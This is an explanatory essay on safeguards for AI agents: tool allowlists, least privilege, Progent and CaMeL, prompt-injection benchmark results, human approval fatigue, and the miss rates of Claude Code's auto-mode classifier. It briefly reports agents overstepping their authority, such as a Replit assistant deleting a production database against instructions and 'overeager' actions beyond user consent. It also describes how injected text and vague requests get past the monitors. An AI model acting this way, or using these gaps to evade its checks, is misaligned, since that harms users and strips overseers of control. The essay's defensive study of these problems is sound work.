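# Restricting an AI agent's actions versus restricting the situations it encounters

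## What does it mean to trust an agent's generalization, and what are the alternatives?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that get information from the world or change something in it. Companies use agents to write code, manage databases and answer customers. An agent in regular use will eventually meet a situation that nobody trained or tested it on. Its generalization is how its trained behaviour carries over to such situations. The developer can trust the agent to generalize well, or can limit the deployment so that less depends on that trust.

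Some limits restrict what an agent can do. For example, a shop can give its agent a tool that looks up orders but not one that deletes them. Other limits restrict the situations the agent encounters, as when the shop sends it routine emails and passes the rest to staff. Many real safeguards do a bit of both, so the two kinds of limit are easy to confuse.

### How an agent works

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Anthropic divides the agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs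 and the files and systems it can reach from there).

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests by email. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The model reads the email and its standing instructions, then calls a tool that looks up the order. The tool returns the price and delivery date as text, and the model reads this and calls a second tool to refund €45. The payment system returns a confirmation or an error, and the model then writes a reply or tries something else.

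The agent's situation at each step is everything it responds to: the request, what it has read so far, and the state of the systems around it. Handling one email therefore involves several situations, and the later ones depend on what the agent did earlier. If it looked up the wrong customer's order at the start, every later step begins from the wrong order.

The shop in this example is invented, but the job is close to one in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests agents on simulated customer service. The benchmark's written retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. The agent must describe any change to an order and get an explicit yes before making it. It should hand the conversation to a person only when the request falls outside the actions it can take.

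That policy can still miss unusual cases. Suppose a widow emails to return something her husband ordered the week before he died. She knows his name and zip code, so she passes the identity check. Returns are within the agent's scope, so if it follows the policy literally, it won't pass the case to a human, even though whoever wrote the policy probably didn't anticipate a case like hers.

### Why testing covers only part of what an agent will meet

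A test set is a sample of situations, usually a small one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One was the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, which left 26. That is a respectable number for a benchmark, but a busy shop might get as many refund emails in a morning.

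Rabanser and colleagues widened the sample by running every task five times, rewording the instructions, injecting tool failures, and changing the formats in which tools returned data. Most models coped well with the failures and new formats, but many had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. Agents that could solve a task also often failed it on another run under identical conditions, so passing a test once does not show that an agent will reliably handle even that same situation. On the customer-service tasks, the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. However, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only some of the changes that agents face in practice.

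The mix of situations an agent encounters can also change after testing ends. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix in training or testing and the mix in use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, lists several causes: tool interfaces change, attackers adapt, the agent's stored memory goes out of date, and tasks run longer than anything in training. For example, if the refund agent's payment provider switches its refund tool from cents to whole euros, a routine entry of 4500 will pay out €4,500 instead of €45.

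The review adds that agents can cause shifts themselves, because their actions change the environment they then respond to. Once customers learn that the agent accepts a photo as proof of damage, they will send more photos, including some fakes.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it. More generally, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

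Not every unseen email is dangerous. If the tests covered kettles and a customer writes about a toaster, the difference doesn't affect what the agent should do. A situation is novel, as the term is used here, if it differs from those in training and testing in a way that changes, or might change, the right action. The widow's email is novel in this sense, but nobody can classify every email beforehand.

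### What training data leave open

Better training would shrink the problem. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Plaut argues that it cannot remove the problem. He gives the example of a robot that makes coffee. In training, the worktop only ever held mugs and ingredients, but in use, a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, neutral or even good, and the training data is consistent with all three. A cleverer learning method would not help, since the data doesn't show which is true.

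The developer can add vases to the training data, but that doesn't settle how the agent will treat the next object missing from it. Plaut argues that no training set covers every case in a sufficiently general setting, and that the world keeps producing situations that were not possible at training time. He does not claim that distribution shift explains every failure; some were already present in training, but nobody noticed them because they were rare.

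The coffee robot may be too ignorant to be a good model of current agents. An agent built on a language model has read a great deal about vases and would not need a special lesson to leave one standing. This should make us more confident about the toaster email, but it helps less when the answer depends on local facts. The model may have read nothing about whether this shop accepts a return from a customer's widow, or how it treats a parcel that a neighbour signed for, so those cases have the same structure as the vase.

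Whoever has to approve the deployment faces a separate difficulty. Even if the agent has a settled way of choosing, people who have watched it in only one setting may be unable to work out what it will choose in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make this precise under assumptions that favor the observer. They assume that the agent always picks the action it expects to do best, that its expectations are exactly right in the training setting, and that the observer has full data on what happened there.

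In their example a medical AI chooses between two treatments. From their equations, treatment 1 leads to a good outcome for 60% of the training patients and treatment 0 for 40%. A hospital then wants to use the system on people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one particular value. Bellot and colleagues write down two different models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are connected. Both models reproduce the training data exactly. For the new patients they come apart:

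| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | The AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients, either model | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The hospital cannot tell from the system's record which model the system is running on. The blood-pressure value was also common in the training data, where 40% of patients already had it without the drug.

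Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action in the new setting. That condition is easier to meet when the new circumstance was likely in training. A clean test record is therefore decent evidence about situations similar to the tests. The evidence weakens as situations become less similar, at a rate that depends on things the observer usually cannot see.

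### Action limits and situation limits

An **action limit** restricts what the agent can do, whatever situation it is in. One such limit on the refund agent is a maximum refund of €100. If a customer asks for €900 back on a laptop, the agent cannot pay it, even if the customer's email includes a good reason.

A **situation limit** restricts which situations reach the agent, regardless of what it could do in them. The shop might let the agent see only emails about orders from the past year. A staff member would handle an email about a three-year-old order, so the agent would never have to work out what a three-year-old warranty means.

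Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Restricting an agent's actions mostly limits the damage, while restricting its situations mostly makes failure less likely by keeping the agent near cases that people have checked.

An instruction in the agent's prompt restricts neither its actions nor the situations it encounters. Writing "never refund more than €100" into the prompt makes large refunds less likely, but whether the agent obeys in a strange case still depends on how it generalizes. Anthropic likewise says that prompts and training in general shape what an agent tends to do but don't change what it could do. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The €100 ceiling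 is an action limit only if the refund tool itself rejects any larger amount. Similarly, the program that sorts the mail should apply the one-year rule before the model reads any of the mail.

To make the difference exact, let x be a situation, A the set of permitted actions, π(x) the action the agent chooses in situation x, and h(x, a) the harm that follows if it takes action a there. The agent's choice can vary between runs, so π(x) is a draw from a range of possible choices. Harm depends on both x and a. If the cracked kettle cost €80, paying the customer that amount does no harm, but paying the same amount to someone posing as her loses the shop €80.

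Trusting an agent's generalization means accepting that the harm h(x, π(x)) will stay tolerably low in every situation x the agent encounters, after checking only some of them. One alternative is to shrink A, the set of actions the agent may take. If refunds are capped at €100, for example, no single refund can lose more than that, whatever the agent's policy π is. Another alternative is to limit the situations the agent encounters. This leaves A unchanged, so someone still has to trust π, but in fewer situations.

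### Sorting the common measures

Sorting the usual safeguards requires a few more terms. An allowlist is a list of permitted tools, commands or destinations; the system refuses everything else. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. An operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed and approved to work. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads in order to make it follow someone else's instructions. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the agent can run without touching anything outside it.

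| Measure | On the refund agent | Limits actions? | Limits situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | Order lookup, refunds and replies only | Yes | No |
| Least privilege | Can read order records, cannot edit them | Yes | No |
| Reversible actions only | Store credit that the shop can cancel, no bank transfers | Yes | No |
| Operating domain | Only emails about orders from the past year | No | Yes |
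| Input filter | A scanner holds back emails that contain prompt injection | No | Yes |
| Handing over unfamiliar cases | Staff answer anything unlike past requests | No | Yes |
| Network block | No access to outside websites | Yes, it stops sending | Yes, it stops reading |
| Sandbox | Runs in a sealed environment with its own files | Yes | Partly, it fixes the surroundings |
| Human approval | A person confirms each refund | Yes, case by case | No |

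A network block restricts both an agent's actions and the situations it encounters. It prevents the agent from sending customer data to a stranger's server and from opening web pages that could contain prompt injections. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that denies network access by default, so its users get both effects from one setting, even if they intended only one.

A sandbox restricts which files and systems an agent can access, and it also makes the agent's surroundings more uniform. For example, when Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, it uses a container whose files last for one session, so files left over from earlier work don't accumulate and create conditions that nobody tested. The container doesn't limit how unusual the user's uploads and requests can be.

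Human approval is a limit on actions that a person decides case by case. Anthropic's apps let users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Blocking removes an action from A in every situation, while requiring approval lets a person decide whether to allow it in the situation at hand, so the limit is only as good as that person's judgement. Plaut doubts this can work at scale, because people are too few and too slow to check each step of so many agents. He would rather train agents to ask for help when they are unsure, which has had moderate success at best so far in his group's video-game tests. Using another AI system as the approver solves the staffing problem, but an approver that has never met a case like the widow's may get it wrong too.

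## How do tool allowlists and least-privilege permissions cap harm?

With a permission rule, someone decides beforehand what the agent may do, and a program applies that decision every time. Computer security researchers worked out the basic principles long before agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included least privilege among them. They also wanted systems to refuse access by default, or, in the words of the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, to base decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". Another principle, complete mediation, requires systems to check every access to every object.

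Refusal by default matters most for the cases nobody thought of. Suppose the shop blocks its refund agent only from the tool that deletes orders. If a software update then adds a tool that merges customer accounts, the agent can use it immediately because nobody has blocked it. With an allowlist, the agent can't use the new tool until someone adds it to the list, even if nobody foresaw the harm it could do.

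### Where the shop can cut the agent's authority

The crudest restriction is to remove tools from the list the model sees. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an email agent whose only task is to summarize a message. It doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete mail, so the system can leave them out. The refund agent doesn't need a tool for changing prices either. The system must also reject calls to the missing tools, since a model can still write a call to a tool it doesn't see.

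An allowlisted tool can still be blocked at a particular step. For example, a refund tool might stay locked until the agent has looked up an order and matched it to the customer's email address. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding whether to authorize each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

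The shop can also restrict a tool's arguments, which are the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool. For a refund on the cracked kettle, the order number must be the one the agent just looked up, the amount can be at most €45, and the money must go back to the card used for the purchase. The agent can't give refunds unless the refund tool is on the allowlist, so most of the protection has to come from rules like these.

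Permissions can also limit how much data a tool returns. The lookup tool could return just the item, price and delivery date instead of the customer's whole record. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) built a gateway that keeps the raw data and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary. The summary has at most eight fields or items per group, cuts long text at 512 characters, and replaces account numbers and email addresses with placeholders. A separate program puts the real values back when it carries out an approved action. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private data, this reduced the share of attacked cases with a leak from 94% to 3%. A gateway like this also partly restricts the situations the agent encounters, because it changes what the agent reads.

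Finally, an agent can start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job. Surapani and colleagues want each sub-agent to have less authority than the agent that started it. If the refund agent starts a sub-agent to examine photos of damage, the sub-agent should get the photos and the product description, but no refund tool. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, go further and create a new agent for each task. This agent receives only the data the task needs, and the system discards the agent afterwards, along with any malicious instructions it picked up.

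### Why the rule has to sit outside the model

Microsoft's security guidance warns against putting these rules only in the agent's prompt, because prompt injection can make the agent ignore them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a guard correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. If the shop's refund agent refused 99% of emails asking it to break its €100 limit, someone who sent 100 such emails would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

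A check inside the refund tool applies the same rule to the hundredth email as to the first. It can still fail if the code has a bug, the shop has set the wrong limit, or the agent has another route to the money, such as a browser with an open session on the payment system. Complete mediation matters because it requires a check on every such route.

The limit also has to cover the right quantity. A cap of €100 per refund still allows a loss of €20,000 on a day with 200 emails, unless a second rule caps the daily total. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of such limits on totals among the main gaps in current systems.

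### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts a checking program between the agent and its tools. The program applies a policy, or list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. When the agent calls a tool, the program checks the rules that forbid calls to it before the rules that allow them, and refuses the call if no rule matches. If the program refuses a call, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

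Writing such a policy by hand for every possible request would take too long, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. As the agent works, a model can propose changes to the policy based on what the tools returned. Because those results may contain prompt injection, Progent applies a change automatically only if the new policy P′ allows no tool calls that the current policy P blocks. Formally, A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows.

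An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, can test whether a change expands an agent's permissions by looking for a counterexample, an action that the new rules allow but the old ones didn't. If the change lowers the maximum refund from €100 to €45, there isn't one. If it raises the maximum from €45 to €100, a €60 refund is a counterexample, so the change expands the agent's permissions and needs approval.

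Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email and nothing else | Starting policy |
| Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent mail posted to Slack, a workplace chat service | Add tools for reading mail, finding the user's Slack name and posting | Expansion, needs approval |
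| The user's Slack name | Allow posts to that name only | Narrowing, automatic |
| A malicious email that asks for the whole inbox | Add the tool for sending email | Expansion, which the approver can refuse |

The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, but the starting policy may still be wrong. The user no longer has to trust the agent to behave well, but does have to trust the policy-writing model to know which calls a request needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hand-written policies can also be wrong or incomplete.

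Shi and colleagues also assume that the user is honest, which may not be true of the refund agent's customers. If a model derived the agent's policy from a customer's email asking for €900, the policy might well allow €900. The shop would have to treat its own standing instructions as the request and the email as untrusted data. It could also use Progent's fixed rules, which take precedence over any policy a model writes. If one of these rules forbids refunds above €100, no later policy can allow them.

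### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, decides the steps of a task in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the refund agent, it would go roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the shop's instructions, but not the customer's email. It writes a short program: read the email, extract the order number and the complaint, look up the order, and refund the price if the complaint is about damage.
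2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter sends the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as the order number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written in code examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

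If the email says to refund the customer's last five orders as well, nothing happens, because the planning model never reads it. The email can still change a value, but the labels make it possible to require that the refund amount come from the order database instead of the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox alone can't do this. If the sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can cause private data to be sent out in a message that looks normal. These controls don't prevent the customer from lying about the damage.

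Planning ahead has drawbacks. The program has to be written before anyone has seen the tthe tools' output, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add a description of the output format to every tool. That is a modest, one-time job, but a harder problem is that some tasks can't be planned from the request alone. For example, the steps for "do what Alice's email asks" depend on what the email says.

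Rules on labels can also be too strict. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If invoices count as untrusted, that policy stops an agent from paying any invoice, because the recipient and amount both come from the invoice.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection with four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a set of attacker goals for each setting, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases.

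The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Code checks the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with no notable loss of completed tasks. These runs automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote its policies, not the guarantee against unapproved expansion. With the starting policy alone, attack success was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the starting policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions. *Bounded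 Agents* (2026) also reports no successful attacks in its tests of Progent with hand-written policies.

CaMeL seems to leave more tasks unfinished. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL reduced attack success on AgentDojo, but that an agent using it completed fewer than half of the tasks even without an attack. An undefended agent completed 82.7%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with two models, and each completed only 18 of 48 tasks with the policy checks on. A different agent that always tracks where data came from completed roughly twice as many, so the strictness of CaMeL's rules seems to explain much of the shortfall.

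Cruder restrictions can also make an agent much less useful. AgentDojo includes a simple defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs and the system removes the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested it on the banking tasks with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. None of the 576 attacks succeeded, though the data are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.7%. The agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without the defence. Only 4.3% of attacks had succeeded against the undefended agent, so the small gain in security did not justify the loss of usefulness. Shi and colleagues blame the method for ignoring the arguments in a tool call, which means it must either remove a tool completely or allow every use of it.

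These figures all concern deliberate attacks. A rule that blocks payments to strangers works just as well when the agent tries to make one by mistake, but AgentDojo doesn't measure such mistakes. They are probably harder to catch with rules like these, because an attacker usually wants something far outside the task, whereas an agent that misreads a complaint issues an ordinary refund that it shouldn't have issued.

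### When nobody knows what access a task will need

Least privilege assumes that someone can say what the job requires. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is feasible for ordinary software. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and other people can check the list against the code. Even so, developers often grant too much access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

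A general-purpose agent has no fixed job and no code that anyone could check in advance. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. A token limited to what the summary needs would block the repair, while a token that covers both tasks would let the assistant rewrite code while it reads issues posted by strangers.

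Novel situations make this worse because the right action in them often needs unusual access. Suppose the widow returns her husband's order after the bank has closed his account. The rule that refunds must go back to the original card now blocks the correct refund. If the shop drops the rule so that the agent can help her, anyone who claims to be a widow can also have a refund sent somewhere other than the original card.

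Several 2026 proposals try to give agents access only for as long as they need it. In Iyer and Babu's system, each risky tool has a condition, such as a confirmed recipient. The tool appears only when it is the next step towards the goal and the condition holds. On their own benchmark, this stopped the targeted attacks, and the agents still completed the tasks that needed risky tools. The protection failed when they let an injected message forge the condition.

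Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a limited budget for temporary extra permissions. A permission uses more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a dangerous combination, such as reading untrusted text, seeing private data, and being able to send or change things. If φ is the share of these three capabilities that the agent has already had in the session, the amount used is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). The multiplier is 1.5 after one capability and 3 after two, and the system always refuses the third. Sub-agents inherit the count, so an agent can't reset it by starting a helper.

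The refund agent reads customers' emails, sees their orders and pays out money, so it would break this rule from the start. The shop would have to split the work between separate sessions. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea yet.

Restrictions hinder an agent much more when its tasks are hard to predict. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks, compared five defences on GPT-4o. On the AgentDojo benchmark, most of the defences still let the agent complete more than half its tasks under attack, but on AgentDyn the agent did much worse with any of them than with no defence.

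*Kairos* reports that an agent under attack completed 5.8% of AgentDyn tasks with Progent, 37.1% with Kairos, and 55.5% with no defence. Kairos reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. Defences that only add instructions to the prompt preserved more of the agent's usefulness, but lowered attack success by at most 10.2 percentage points.

These figures count all unfinished tasks, including any that fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's permissions. Iyer and Babu propose a more direct measure, the share of tasks that fail because a tool the agent legitimately needed never became available. The approver's settings also matter, because if Progent refuses every expansion, an agent can't finish any task that turns out to need more access than the request suggested.

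## How well do people and classifiers decide which actions to allow?

Someone has to judge actions like the widow's refund one at a time, because no fixed rule handles them well. Another example is the force-push, a command that programmers use to overwrite a project's shared history with one person's version. It is routine on a branch (a separate line of work) that nobody else uses, but on a shared branch it can erase a colleague's work.

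Claude Code has two ways to decide which actions to allow. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions instead. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

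### How people answer permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

To see whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. Its published counts give this breakdown:

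| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

People also became less likely to block dangerous commands, a decline known as approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

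The testers worked in an artificial setting with no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about borderline ones. The comparison also leaves out safe commands that either side would have blocked, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

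People did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. The short sessions and plain-language prompts probably helped. The unwanted actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were much milder than Anthropic's, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

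For a second group in the study, a model handled 8 of the actions and prompted participants about the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones. These participants still approved 46% of the unwanted actions, so removing the routine prompts didn't make people stricter about the rest.

Approval fatigue also seems to affect people who review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But some may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good.

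Even an attentive person can approve a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

### How users loosen their own rules

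Users who tire of the prompts can turn many of them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. A narrow rule might only let the agent run a project's tests. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

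People sometimes approve an agent's actions for reasons other than trust. In a small survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

Asking users to set rules in advance may not help much either. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when prompted, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who were asked to approve each action.

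Anthropic's classifier therefore often either replaces a user's cursory check or adds a check where there was none. While auto mode is on, it also suspends very broad allow-rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the process roughly as follows:

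1. Rules enforced by code settle the clear cases. Claude can read files and edit the project's own files without review, for example, and the user's remaining rules still apply.
2. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
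4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent learns the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The first stage is quick and uses little compute, but it blocks many harmless actions. The second stage needs more compute, so it runs only on the actions that the first stage flags.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations. Otherwise an agent about to delete a database could write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, and the classifier might believe it. Anthropic also removes what the tools returned, since that text could contain prompt injection. (A separate probe screens it for the agent.)

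Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, it can't tell whether an agent cancelling a job called "abc123" found that name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic tried including them, though, the classifier did worse on a test set of real dangerous actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

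### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's March results cover ordinary tool calls by its employees, real "overeager" actions (those in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized), and synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000 calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
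| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents many needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Those cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Under Anthropic's current instructions, only a direct and specific request counts as consent, such as "force-push this branch". Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed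 its drawbacks.

Knowledge about dangerous commands should carry over well to new projects, since a force-push does much the same thing everywhere. It is harder to learn in advance whether a vague request covers a force-push, because that depends on what this user meant and who else uses the branch. The agent faces the same difficulty with the widow's email.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about an action's target, reach or risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to the project's own files, which skip the classifier. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their figures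 don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was so different. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and added rules, so today's rates may differ.

Some commands look harmless but run harmful code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files but can delete a project's source code if someone has written its build file that way. Their approval system first runs each command in a sandbox, then shows an AI approver which files the command changed and which connections it attempted. If the approver rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state.

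When harm was hidden inside a tool, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode's own classifier and 6.9% with this system in its place. On a broader set of tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so these results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

They also paired each dangerous task with a safe one that used the same command, which showed that being stricter can't make up for missing information. An approver that saw the whole conversation but not the effects blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks, compared with 1.0% when it had the effects report.

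### Moving the trust to a second model

A fixed rule, such as the €100 refund cap, permits the same set of actions, A, in every situation. If a classifier decides instead, a learned model chooses the permitted set A(x) for each situation x. That model also has to generalize, so this approach moves much of the trust from the agent to the classifier.

Decisions about which actions to allow can also vary when the situation stays the same. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five defences, including auto mode, would allow various tool calls that a task didn't need. The amount of unnecessary access the defences left open depended on which model made the decisions, and it also changed when the researchers repeated the same questions.

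An imperfect second check still lowers the risk. Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions per 1,000 sessions. If the check misses 17% of them, 1.7 get through on average. If most of the attempts come from situations like the vague requests that Ji and colleagues tested, where the miss rate was 70.3%, about 7 get through. That is fewer than 10, but a developer who assumed a 17% miss rate everywhere would underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

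A second check adds more when it fails in different cases from the first. In Anthropic's tester study, people blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

An agent and a classifier from the same company may also share blind spots. Claude Code's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic says the classifier may use the same model as the agent if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Hiding the agent's explanations stops the agent from persuading the classifier to make a mistake, but doesn't give the classifier any information the agent lacks. Running the command in a sandbox first can provide such information. Claude Code takes a smaller step by checking for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and showing the classifier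 the result.

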